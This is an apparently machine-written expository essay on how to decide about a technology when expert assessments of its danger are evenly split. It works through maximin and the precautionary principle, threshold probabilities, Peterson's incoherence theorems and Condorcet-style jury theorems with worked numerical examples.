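# How to act when expert assessments of a technology's danger are evenly split

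## What an even split is and what a decision rule must settle

Expert assessments of a technology's danger are evenly split when about half the experts call it dangerous, about half call it safe, and there is no sign that either group is more reliable. Someone must still decide whether to approve the technology. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and regulators have proposed several rules for making that decision: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, combine the experts' probabilities into one, or keep the assessments separate and look for an option that is acceptable under all of them. The problem is older than the dispute over artificial intelligence, where it is unclear how evenly the experts are split.

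The physicist Alvin Weinberg described a typical case in the 1970s. A nuclear reactor has control rods, which restrain the chain reaction. Experts agree that if every rod failed at the same moment and no other safeguard worked, the result would be a catastrophe. They disagree about whether all the rods could fail together. All of them think the probability is extremely small, but some insist that the event is incredible and others that it is not. Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific" because they look like factual questions but science cannot answer them. *Expert Disagreement* (Sandman 2017), an essay by a risk-communication consultant, retells the example and adds a second question. A licensing body must also decide whether a probability that small, and that poorly known, is acceptable for an accident of that kind, and the experts have no special authority on that question.

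### Three situations with one name

Suppose that ten experts each judge a technology "dangerous" or "safe", and the vote is tied. Each expert has estimated the probability of disaster and compared it with the level of risk she finds tolerable, but the decision-maker sees only her verdict. All ten might put the chance of disaster at 1%. If five think that risk is far too high given the technology's benefits and five think it is acceptable, the vote is tied even though the experts agree on the facts. They could also tie if they all put the chance at 10%, or at one in a million.

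If five of ten experts call a technology dangerous, that does not mean the chance of harm is 50%. Even if we grant that two equally credible camps each have an even chance of being right, that chance applies to whatever the experts meant by "dangerous", such as that the probability of disaster is above 5%. Similarly, a bridge can have an even chance of being overloaded without having an even chance of falling today.

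A panel can also divide over the probabilities themselves. In this report's running example, five of ten equally credible experts give a 0.1% chance of disaster and the other five give 20%. They disagree about the facts, and their estimates differ by a factor of 200. None of them puts the chance at 50%, and even someone who thought the two figures equally likely to be right would put it at about 10%.

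The hardest case is when several models compete and nobody has grounds for ranking them. In the control rod example, one model treats the rods' failures as independent, so if each of four rods has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of losing all four is one in a trillion. A rival model allows for a common cause, a flaw in the metal that all four share, and the chance might then be one in ten thousand. Each number is conditional on its model. Five experts may use one model and five the other without any of them being able to say how likely their own is to be correct, and this even split does not make each model 50% likely.

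Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives a milder medical version. Two doctors in one practice have examined the same patient and read the same literature. Theory A is simpler, but theory B fits the data a little better. One doctor, more impressed by simplicity, gives A a 65% probability, while her colleague gives B 65%. The theories call for incompatible treatments, one of them excruciating. These doctors at least assign probabilities to their theories, so their dispute is between two camps with different figures. Without the percentages, they would have only two unranked theories.

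### When the camps deserve equal weight

Equal weight means counting each expert's assessment the same because nothing shows that one is more reliable. That is a claim about the decision-maker's evidence, and she has to look before she can make it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson who cannot judge the subject for herself might still have reason to trust one of two rival experts over the other. He listed five kinds of evidence:

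- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from further experts;
- appraisals of the rivals by other experts, including the credentials they have earned;
- interests and biases;
- past track records.

A layperson who cannot check a single technical premise may still notice that one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes while the opponent never manages a rebuttal. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one, since trained debaters can fake it. As evidence that interests can bias experts, he cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse on a given day in a given town,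 but anyone there can check the prediction when the day arrives. Predictions about a disaster that has never happened can't yet be checked this way, so the decision-maker must rely on the experts' record on other questions, which may not show how accurate they are on this one.

Counting heads is harder than it looks. Write H for the hypothesis that the technology is dangerous, and X and Y for two experts' belief in it. How strongly their agreement supports H depends on how much likelier that agreement is if H is true than if H is false:

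P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

If Y repeats whatever X believes, the last bracket equals 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. The same holds if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to follow when X is right than when X is wrong. Coady's *When experts disagree* objects that the general principle behind this argument is not always true and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. But the algebra does follow from this condition, so the practical issue is whether a particular follower meets it.

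A tied vote can strongly favour one side if the experts on the other side did not reach their views independently. Suppose that each expert who thinks independently is twice as likely to be right as wrong, and that five experts reached the verdict "dangerous" independently while the five who say "safe" all took their view from one teacher. The five independent verdicts multiply to a factor of 32 in favour of danger, the five "safe" verdicts together contribute a single factor of 2 in favour of safety, and the vote as a whole favours danger by 16 to 1. Such dependence is common. Sandman observes that most people who pass for experts on a question have not done the research or even read the main studies, and know mainly what the specialists are supposed to have concluded. He also found that many apparent splits were between fields, with chemists and toxicologists tending to rate an industrial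 hazard lower than epidemiologists did.

When a decision-maker has looked for a reason to favor one camp and found none, the philosophical case for treating them alike comes from work on disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally likely to be right about a question when they disagree. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Over many dinners, each has been right equally often when they differed, and neither is tired or has drunk more wine. Each should give the two answers roughly equal credence.

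Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for what he calls the equal weight view. In his example, you and a friend, whom you regard as an equally good judge, watch a long series of horse races and disagree about many of the winners, without being told the results. If you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in each dispute, then by the end you could be nearly certain that you were the better judge, on no evidence except that the two of you had disagreed. That is absurd, so you should be 50% confident. But if you knew beforehand that your friend judges badly in hot weather, and the day was hot, you should favour your own view by as much as that knowledge warrants.

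The main objection to splitting the difference is that it lets people's opinions outweigh the evidence they are based on. Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two people with the same evidence who give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The evidence supports 0.2. Splitting the difference moves both to 0.5, as though the person who read the evidence correctly had no more right to her figure than the one who misread it. Worse, two people who both overrate a hypothesis, at 0.7 and 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.3, can compromise on 0.8 and count as reasonable.

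I think this is a serious objection to equal weight as advice for the experts, but it has much less force for the person who consults them. Kelly concedes that an outsider who knows only the two opinions and that both parties are equally well informed does at least as well with 0.5 as with any other number. Many officials, but not all, are close to that position. A regulator whose own engineers can read the safety case has access to some of the original evidence, so a tie among outside advisers should not cancel what the engineers find.

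Critics object that equal weight would force people to suspend judgement on nearly everything controversial. Elga replies that in messy disputes people seldom regard their opponents as peers. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but they also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those, so she has no reason to expect Beth to be right about abortion. This reasoning lets people keep their convictions, but a minister who uses it will always find that the credible experts are the ones who share her outlook. She needs grounds for ranking the experts that are independent of her own side of the dispute, and where she has none, equal weight is the defensible starting point.

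Giving the experts equal weight does not settle how to use those weights. Elga warns that the equal weight view does not, in general, require averaging probabilities, and Jehle and Fitelson's *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) shows that several obvious ways of making the view precise are untenable.

### The threshold probability

To see what hangs on the disagreement, put values on the outcomes. In the running example, proceeding gains 1 if the technology proves safe and loses L if there is a disaster, while holding back yields 0. L is therefore the size of the loss measured against the benefit. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability of disaster, proceeding has an expected value of

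(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − p(1 + L).

This is positive when p is below 1/(1 + L) and negative when p is above it. That fraction is the threshold probability, above which holding back has the higher expected value. For L = 19 it is 1/20, or 5%. For L = 5 it is 1/6, or 16.7%. In both cases, the two camps fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

| Loss L | Threshold probability | Expected value of proceeding at 0.1% | Expected value of proceeding at 20% |
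|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | +0.996 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 16.7% | +0.994 | −0.2 |
| 19 | 5% | +0.98 | −3 |
| 1,999 | 0.05% | −1 | −399 |

The top and bottom rows show that experts can be split over probabilities without being split over what to do. The limits are easy to find using odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. So 20% is odds of 1 to 4, 5% is 1 to 19, and 0.1% is 1 to 999. The threshold in odds is 1 to L. Going ahead is better on both camps' figures when L is below 4, and holding back is better on both when L is above 999. The decision-maker needs a rule for divided experts only when L is between those values, so she should check that first.

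The experts supply p but not L, which depends on how bad the disaster would be, who would suffer it and how much anyone wants the benefit. Sandman argues that specialists deserve special credibility on "How safe is X?" but not on "How safe is safe enough?", even if they all agree. His example is the 1989 American dispute over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to phase it out slowly, while the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted it banned immediately. The agency's estimate of the risk was lower by a factor of ten or perhaps a hundred (Sandman no longer remembers which). He asked a spokesperson on each side whether they would change their position if the other side's number were correct, and both said no. In the terms used here, the environmental group's threshold was below both estimates and the agency's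 was above both, so no amount of research on the size of the risk would have ended the dispute.

This is a good reason to ask experts for probabilities instead of verdicts. Two experts who both put the chance of disaster at 10% will give opposite verdicts if one assumes L = 5 and the other assumes L = 19. A decision-maker who receives only their verdicts is letting them choose L for her.

### Risk and ambiguity

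The threshold formula takes a single probability p, but the panel has offered two. Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities are known and of ambiguity when it is uncertain which probability is right. If drawing a red ball means disaster, drawing from an urn of 1,000 balls, exactly 100 of them red, is a case of risk. Someone facing the ten experts is in a state of ambiguity, like a person drawing from an urn of 1,000 balls that holds either 1 red ball or 200, with no information about which.

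A person who thought the two possible contents of the second urn equally likely would expect it to hold 100.5 red balls, and could treat it as practically the same gamble as the first. But her only basis for thinking them equally likely would be that five people said one thing and five equally credible people said another. The rules for an even split differ mainly over whether that is enough to justify treating them as equally likely.

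## Theory: the case for taking the safer option

Under the safer-option rule, a decision-maker whose experts are evenly split chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. She can compare worst outcomes without probabilities, so she does not have to settle whether the two camps are equally likely to be right. That makes the rule attractive in such cases, but it also means she may ignore what the experts know.

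The rule is closely related to the precautionary principle, a family of legal and ethical principles under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm. Philosophers have mostly debated the rule under that name.

### A tie-breaker, a presumption or a veto

In its mildest form, the rule is a tie-breaker that applies only when proceeding and holding back have the same expected value. Someone who thinks the two camps in the running example are equally likely to be right puts the chance of disaster at 10.05%, and the two options tie for her only if L is about 8.95. She should proceed if L is 8.9 and hold back if it is 9, so she would almost never use the tie-breaker.

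*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) describes a rule that uses caution only as a tie-breaker. The decision-maker first discards any option that is not best on at least one of the probabilities she admits. If more than one option remains, she chooses the one whose lowest expected value is highest, a test called maxmin expected utility. With L at 19, proceeding is best at 0.1% and holding back is best at 20%, so both options remain. The lowest expected value is −3 for proceeding and 0 for holding back, so she holds back. With L at 3, proceeding is best at both probabilities, so she discards holding back and proceeds.

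A presumption is stronger, because the decision-maker holds back until the technology's proponents show, to some stated standard, that it is safe enough. They need not prove absolute safety. Critics sometimes assume they must, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls a misconception. If the standard is a chance of disaster below 1%, an even split between 0.1% and 20% does not meet it. The proponents could still meet it later, for instance by showing that the five pessimists all relied on a faulty measurement. The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns, because a company has a reason to test its product if it has to show that the product is safe, but may prefer not to find out if the product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise.

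In its strongest form, the case for the safer option gives the pessimists a veto that no evidence from the other side can lift. In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a similar rule, which excludes any act that has a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. One pessimist among ten experts can then block the technology as effectively as five. In the running example, even the optimists' estimate of 0.1% is enough to block it.

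### Maximin ignores the experts' figures

Decision theorists call the rule in its pure form maximin, because it maximises the minimum. In the running example, the comparison looks like this:

| | Outcome if safe | Outcome if disaster | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1 | −L | −L |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Holding back has the better worst case whenever L is above zero. The table doesn't include the experts' figures, so a decision-maker who follows maximin would hold back whether all ten experts said 20% or all ten said one in a billion. She holds back even when L is 3, although proceeding then has the higher expected value at both 0.1% and 20%. Maximin over outcomes gives the same answer whether or not the experts are split, so it is not really a way of handling an even split. The experts' assessments matter only if they can rule out disaster completely.

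In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik gives the example of a company that develops two pesticides and runs one preliminary study on each. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, and pesticide B shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes the worst about anything unproven ignores this evidence and must put as much effort into controlling B as A. Tomasik would instead assign rough probabilities of causing cancer, such as 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, and act on those. He admits that the figures are somewhat arbitrary, but considers them less arbitrary than assuming 1.0 for both.

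Following maximin can also mean giving up a large benefit to avoid a small loss. Suppose one option yields 7 in better circumstances and 6 in worse ones, while another yields 15 or 5. A decision-maker using maximin takes the first because its worst outcome is one unit higher. If the better circumstances have a 99% chance, she gives up an expected value of 14.9 for one of 6.99.

### Conditions that make maximin reasonable

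For these reasons, philosophers who defend maximin usually restrict it. Stephen Gardiner's core precautionary principle (2006) takes its conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, maximin is appropriate when:

- nobody can know the likelihoods of the outcomes, or any estimate is extremely insecure;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
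- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

Gardiner gives the everyday example of insurance. A homeowner pays a premium she will hardly miss to rule out a loss she could not bear.

If five of ten credible experts warn of a disaster, the threat is presumably realistic, and the gap between the two camps makes any single estimate hard to rely on. The conditions about gains and unacceptable outcomes are harder to satisfy. They in effect require L to be very large, and once L passes 999, holding back is the better choice on both camps' figures anyway. A decision-maker who comfortably satisfies those conditions may therefore not need maximin.

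The philosopher Greg Bognar has argued that this is true in general. If people treat outcomes of unknown probability as equally likely and maximise expected value, they reach Gardiner's conclusions in the cases his principle covers, and they also get an answer in the cases it does not. Steel similarly complains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that several competing rules agree on it, and that they do not show what to do when the precaution is expensive or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether a single rule captures even the clear cases, and argues that the varied precautions used in navigation fit people's intuitions better.

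One reply to Bognar uses what Sven Ove Hansson calls the tuxedo fallacy, which is treating an uncertain world like a casino, where the odds are known. Someone who assigns 50% to each of two unranked models has a number to calculate with but has learned nothing about the models. This reply is strong when experts offer no figures, but weaker in the running example when L is above 999, because the conclusion is then the same however she weights the camps. Jonathan Aldred's different defence is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. In that case L has no finite value and the threshold formula does not apply.

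The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a prominent critic of strong precaution, but he accepts something like maximin within limits. His anti-catastrophe principle covers catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gives three grounds for a principle of this kind. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and acting under uncertainty differs from acting on known probabilities. The first two are reasons to calculate expected values properly and act on them, so only the third is a reason to use another rule.

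Steel wants a principle that covers more than the easy cases. He treats it as a sentence with three blanks: if a threat meets a certain harm condition, and the evidence for it meets a certain knowledge condition, then take a certain precaution. The blanks must be filled in consistently, so that the completed sentence does not also recommend against its own precaution. They must also be filled in efficiently, which means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

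Suppose a regulator follows the rule "if half of the credible experts put the chance of a disaster above 1%, ban the technology." She then learns that half of them also see more than a 1% chance that a ban would cause an equally bad disaster, perhaps because the technology would have prevented an epidemic. Her rule now supports both imposing and rejecting the ban, so she has to require stronger evidence or find another precaution. If a small supervised trial met the same safety target without that danger, she should prefer it to the ban and to any more expensive measure that also met the target.

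### When one error is worse than the other

Another argument for caution, which does not rely on maximin, starts from the two mistakes a regulator can make. She can block a safe technology (a false alarm) or approve a dangerous one (a missed danger). Scientists usually guard more carefully against false alarms, because a false claim that enters the literature misleads later research. Several philosophers argue that regulators should guard more carefully against missed dangers, because wrongly believing that a substance is safe can be disastrous.

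Expected value already accounts for disasters being worse than delays. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed disaster does L units, the probability of disaster at which a regulator should block a technology depends on both. When L is 19, she should be willing to block 19 safe technologies to stop one that would have caused a disaster. She needs no extra principle to justify this, and if she adds a safety margin because disasters are worse than delays, she counts that difference twice.

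The threshold formula does not account for irreversibility. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision-maker is uncertain, may learn more later, and could not undo some of her options, the reversible options are worth more than they first appear. This extra worth is called quasi-option value. For example, a government that leaves a rainforest standing can still log it next year, but once it has cut the trees down it can hardly restore the forest.

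For example, suppose L = 5 and a decision-maker thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right. Proceeding now is worth 0.994 if the 0.1% camp is right and −0.2 if the 20% camp is right. The average is 0.397, which is better than never proceeding. But suppose a year of research would show which camp is right. She could then proceed only if it was the 0.1% camp, so waiting is worth half of 0.994, or 0.497, minus the loss from the delay. If that loss is less than 0.1, a tenth of the technology's benefit, she should wait. This follows from expected value alone and doesn't require any special aversion to risk.

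Whether waiting is better depends on what the research would reveal and what would be lost in the meantime. If the experts would still be evenly split after a year, a decision-maker who waited would lose a year of the technology's benefits and learn nothing. If she could launch the technology now and withdraw it in a year with no harm done, she could do the research in the meantime, and waiting would have no advantage. Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke point out that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so a government that puts off cutting emissions cannot undo the effects of the delay.

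Tomasik thinks that delaying a novel, transformative technology usually does little harm. If molecular nanotechnology works, people can use it for billions of years, so a slow start would lose only a small share of the benefit, while a bad start could do lasting damage. He adds that cautious developers cannot go too slowly if less scrupulous ones might overtake them, because the technology could then arrive even if the cautious ones waited.

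Steel also offers historical evidence that the two errors have been unequal. He finds many cases in which governments responded late to early warnings and serious, lasting harm followed. In supposed cases of excessive precaution, he finds that governments had often imposed no regulation, and that the measures they did take were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. This evidence supports correcting for habitual delay, but it probably understates the harm caution does, because historians cannot identify the people who suffered because a medicine was never developed.

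### Whether precaution forbids precaution

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that there is no safe option. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. A strong principle that requires regulation whenever there might be a risk would therefore also forbid the regulation it requires. He rejects it "because it leads in no direction at all." He thinks it is impossible to take precautions against everything at once, but he does not object to paying to avoid a small chance of disaster. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he compares such spending to insurance and says that it can be worth the cost.

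The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein attacks an unusual version of the principle. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. His argument works for the saccharin label, since nobody expected a label to cause a catastrophe, but it does not help when the technology itself might prevent one.

Steel criticizes several other defenders' attempts to keep the principle from forbidding the precautions it recommends. Some would ignore any danger below a minimum standard of evidence, but the contradiction remains whenever the precaution's own harms also meet that standard. Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger that prompted it. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection need not consider resistant bacteria at the same time. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a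 plausible and serious harm. Others say that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. But a government that imposes a ban causes any harm that results from it, so this argument would count against regulation.

Steel's consistency requirement does better because the regulator must judge the precaution by the same standard as the technology. She may still find no precaution that passes.

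Maximin is not open to the charge of paralysis, since it compares the worst cases of all the options, but its answer can be surprising. In Hansson's example, a lake seems to be dying, and officials could add iron acetate, which would do some harm to land animals that drink from it. Scientists hold three opinions: the treatment will save the lake, the lake will recover by itself, or it will die whatever anyone does. If the death of the lake is valued at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5, the worst case with treatment is −17, because the lake dies anyway and the animals suffer. The worst case without treatment is −12. Under maximin the officials do nothing, solely because some scientists think nothing can help. Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice, but many people would call the treatment the precaution. And if two options have equally bad worst cases, maximin cannot separate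 them, and the decision-maker has to ask the experts how likely each worst case is.

### Remote possibilities and Peterson's theorems

If any possibility of disaster is enough reason to stop a technology, then a far-fetched scenario is enough reason to stop any technology. The usual reply is that a threat must be credible. David Resnik, for example, requires scientific arguments that the threat is plausible, such as a precedent or an analogy with something already understood. Five credible experts who warn of a disaster can normally supply such arguments. But once a threat passes this test, a follower of maximin treats a 0.1% chance of it exactly like a 20% chance.

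A defender could let probability matter by preferring whichever option is less likely to cause a disaster. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved two theorems against rules of this kind, and Stewart has since proved them from weaker assumptions. The first theorem applies to a rule that treats two options as equally acceptable if they are equally likely to cause some disaster. Suppose that two options each have a 2% chance of disaster. The first option has a 1.5% chance of killing a million people and a 0.5% chance of killing a thousand, while the second has these chances reversed. The second option is plainly better, but the rule treats them alike. A defender can repair this by distinguishing worse disasters from milder ones.

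Peterson's other theorem is more troublesome because it applies to a more moderate rule. This rule requires a decision-maker to reject an option that is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a disaster, provided neither chance is negligible. Peterson shows that the rule conflicts with other requirements on rational choice, including that a better chance of ordinary benefits can exactly balance some increase in the chance of disaster. Steel objects that exact balance makes no sense when people have only rough rankings such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence."

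In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) answers that exact balance is unnecessary. He assumes only that a large enough benefit can at least make up for some non-negligible increase in risk. Suppose the rule ignores differences in risk below one percentage point. A government compares a series of policies, each adding half a point of risk and enough benefit to be at least as good as the one before. After three steps the risk has risen by 1.5 points, so the rule requires the government to prefer the first policy to the last. The government's preferences are then circular, because it also ranks each policy at least as high as the one before.

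Ignoring risks below a fixed probability avoids the circularity but allows small risks to add up. If the limit is 1%, a regulator could approve ten products that each carry an independent 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 4.9%, well above the limit. Stefánsson concludes that to avoid this, the regulator would have to evaluate everything she will ever consider at the same time, which nobody can do.

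Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects the assumption about trade-offs. If a catastrophe is too bad for ordinary benefits to make up for, a defender of precaution should not accept this assumption. In Stewart's version of the theorem, the conflict arises if she grants even one case where an option is acceptable despite being sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a catastrophe.

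Put that way, the theorem comes close to restating the disagreement. Someone can refuse all such trades without contradicting herself, but the theorem shows that she cannot make even one exception, however large the benefit. Stefánsson finds that position too implausible to take seriously, and Steel notes that defenders of precaution often reject it as a caricature of their view. Those defenders need a rule that allows some trades, so they need at least rough estimates of how likely the disaster is.

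### What the rule adds to expected value

When L is above 999 in the running example, expected value favours the safer option on either camp's figure, so the safer-option rule adds nothing. When L is below 4, maximin selects the safer option even though both figures favour the other one, and it is hard to see why anyone should want that unless they distrust all ten experts. Between those values, the camps' figures favour opposite acts, and the rule gives a decision-maker who has no grounds for weighting the camps a reason to choose.

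Precaution can also add something when she does have a single probability. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that rational people may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify, while still counting the good ones. In the running example, proceeding yields at least −L, and with probability 1 − p it yields 1 + L more than that. An ordinary expected-value calculation multiplies this improvement by 1 − p. A cautious person might multiply it by the smaller number (1 − p)², so that proceeding is worth

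−L + (1 − p)² × (1 + L).

With L at 5, she holds back once the chance of disaster exceeds about 8.7%, instead of 16.7%. If she puts that chance at 10.05%, proceeding is worth −0.15 to her and she holds back, although its ordinary expected value is +0.397. If all ten experts said 0.1%, she would go ahead. She is cautious, but unlike a follower of maximin, she still takes the experts' estimates into account.

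Buchak thinks people can partly decide for themselves how cautious to be, but a government chooses for other people. She argues that when we do not know someone's attitude to risk, we should presume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. Her argument is most persuasive when the people who would suffer the disaster are not the ones who want the benefit. If the technology is a treatment and the same patients could gain or lose from it, some may reasonably prefer to take the chance.

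Buchak also points out that attitudes to risk matter less when a gamble is repeated. Reasonable people may differ over whether to take a certain four dollars or a coin flip that pays ten dollars or nothing. Nearly all of them should take the flips if they are offered a long series of such choices, because the flips will almost certainly average close to five dollars each. A regulator who approves hundreds of products whose failures would be small, independent and recoverable is in much the same position and can rely on expected value. She has more reason for extra caution if a single failure could be so bad that no later success would make up for it.

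## Theory: what a tied vote tells you

Under maximin, the experts' verdicts make no difference. A decision-maker who wants a probability to compare with her threshold can instead treat each verdict as evidence, much as a doctor treats the result of an imperfect test. What she learns from a tie depends on how often the experts call a technology dangerous when it is dangerous and how often they do so when it is safe. Depending on those two rates, a 5–5 vote can be strong evidence that the technology is safe, strong evidence that it is dangerous, or no evidence either way.

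### Equal error rates

Let H be the hypothesis that the technology has a flaw that will cause a disaster. The probability of H is then the p that she compares with the threshold, and every verdict is either right or wrong. Bayes' theorem gives

odds of H after the vote = odds of H before the vote × P(vote | H) / P(vote | not H).

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The odds before the vote depend on what she already knew, such as how often similar technologies have turned out to be dangerous.

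The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet studied votes of this kind in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his theorem in modern form. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a larger odd-sized group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

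Condorcet's theorem describes a vote that nobody has taken yet. A decision-maker who has already counted the votes needs the probability of H given that count, which List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derived from Bayes' theorem. Suppose h experts say "dangerous" and k say "safe", and each is right with probability q whether or not H is true. If H is true, h experts are right and k are wrong, which has probability C × q^h × (1 − q)^k, where C is the number of ways to arrange the votes. If H is false, the probability is C × (1 − q)^h × q^k. Dividing one by the other gives

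likelihood ratio = [q / (1 − q)]^(h − k).

A vote's strength as evidence depends only on its margin. A vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a unanimous vote of 12, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. In a tie the exponent is zero, so the ratio is 1 however many experts there are and however good they are. If one in a hundred similar technologies has proved dangerous, the chance of danger after a tied vote is still 1%, not 50%.

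This derivation assumes that the decision-maker knows q. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, argue that she can also learn about q from the vote, since a close result suggests that the experts find the question hard. They start by treating every accuracy between 50% and 100% as equally likely, in which case a 5–5 vote lowers the experts' expected accuracy from 75% to about 61% but still favours neither side. Learning about q matters more for narrow majorities. If the margin stays fixed while the panel grows, the majority's chance of being wrong rises towards one half, so a lead of two votes among a thousand experts is worth little more than a tie.

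Disagreement alone does not show that experts are incompetent. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent from the rest in about 61% of cases, although the majority is almost certain to be right. An exact tie is stronger evidence of low accuracy. Ten independent experts split 5–5 about 10% of the time if each is right 70% of the time, but only 0.15% of the time if each is right 90% of the time. When a panel with an excellent reputation ties, the most likely explanation is that its members are less accurate on this question than on the ones that earned them the reputation.

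### Unequal error rates

Experts need not be equally good at recognising danger and recognising safety. Suppose each of the ten raises the alarm with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not. They seldom miss a danger but often raise false alarms. With C = 252 ways to arrange five alarms among ten experts, the probability of a tie is

- 252 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 0.15%, if the technology is dangerous;
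- 252 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6⁵, or about 20%, if it is safe.

The likelihood ratio is (0.9 × 0.1)⁵ / (0.4 × 0.6)⁵ = (0.09/0.24)⁵, or about 0.007, so the tie is strong evidence of safety. If the danger were real, about nine of these experts should have raised the alarm, but only five did.

Now suppose that the experts are reluctant to raise the alarm, and do so with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not. The ratio becomes (0.6 × 0.4)⁵ / (0.1 × 0.9)⁵ = (0.24/0.09)⁵, or about 135. If the technology were safe, on average only one of the ten experts would raise the alarm, so five alarms are strong evidence of danger.

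Much smaller differences in the error rates can still change the decision. The table starts from a 10% chance of danger before the vote.

| P(alarm) if dangerous | P(alarm) if safe | Likelihood ratio of a 5–5 tie | Chance of danger after the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 2.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.007 | 0.08% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 135 | 94% |

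When L is 19 and the threshold is 5%, a decision-maker would hold back in the first row and proceed in the second, even though the experts in the two rows are nearly alike.

Even when most experts raise the alarm, their vote can be evidence of safety. If each expert raises the alarm with probability 0.9 when the technology is dangerous and 0.4 when it is safe, each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while each "safe" verdict divides them by 6. Six alarms against four "safe" verdicts therefore favour safety by 10 to 1, and a vote of ten experts favours danger only if at least seven raise the alarm.

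Which pattern is more likely depends on which mistake the experts have more reason to fear. Advisers who would be blamed for a missed disaster have a reason to raise the alarm on thin evidence, so a tie among them is reassuring. Researchers usually guard mainly against false alarms, which makes them more like the reluctant panel, so a tie among them should worry the decision-maker. Experts with a low tolerance for risk will also raise more alarms, both true and false.

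List shows that when the two kinds of error differ, the same vote margin becomes stronger evidence for one side as the panel grows. For the panel with rates of 0.9 and 0.4, a 10–10 tie favours safety by about 18,000 to 1, and a 50–50 tie would favour it by more than a billion trillion to one. A split among a hundred people doesn't justify that much confidence. The calculation goes wrong by treating their assessments as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

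### Shared training, data and incentives

The same things can influence experts who have never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among the common causes that make votes go right or wrong together, even in a secret ballot. A shared incentive has the same effect, for example when all ten experts hope for work from the company that makes the technology.

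The simplest case is a panel of two schools. Five experts learned one method and reach one verdict, and the other five learned a rival method and reach the opposite one. If the members of a school always vote together, the decision-maker has two independent verdicts, not ten. The likelihood ratios of 0.007 and 135 move closer to 1, becoming 0.09/0.24 and 0.24/0.09, or about 0.38 and 2.7.

Shared data also limit what a vote can tell you. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". She will conclude that the evidence in court was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. Because the jurors are independent only in how they interpret the evidence, adding more of them can correct mistakes of interpretation but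 can't make up for misleading evidence.

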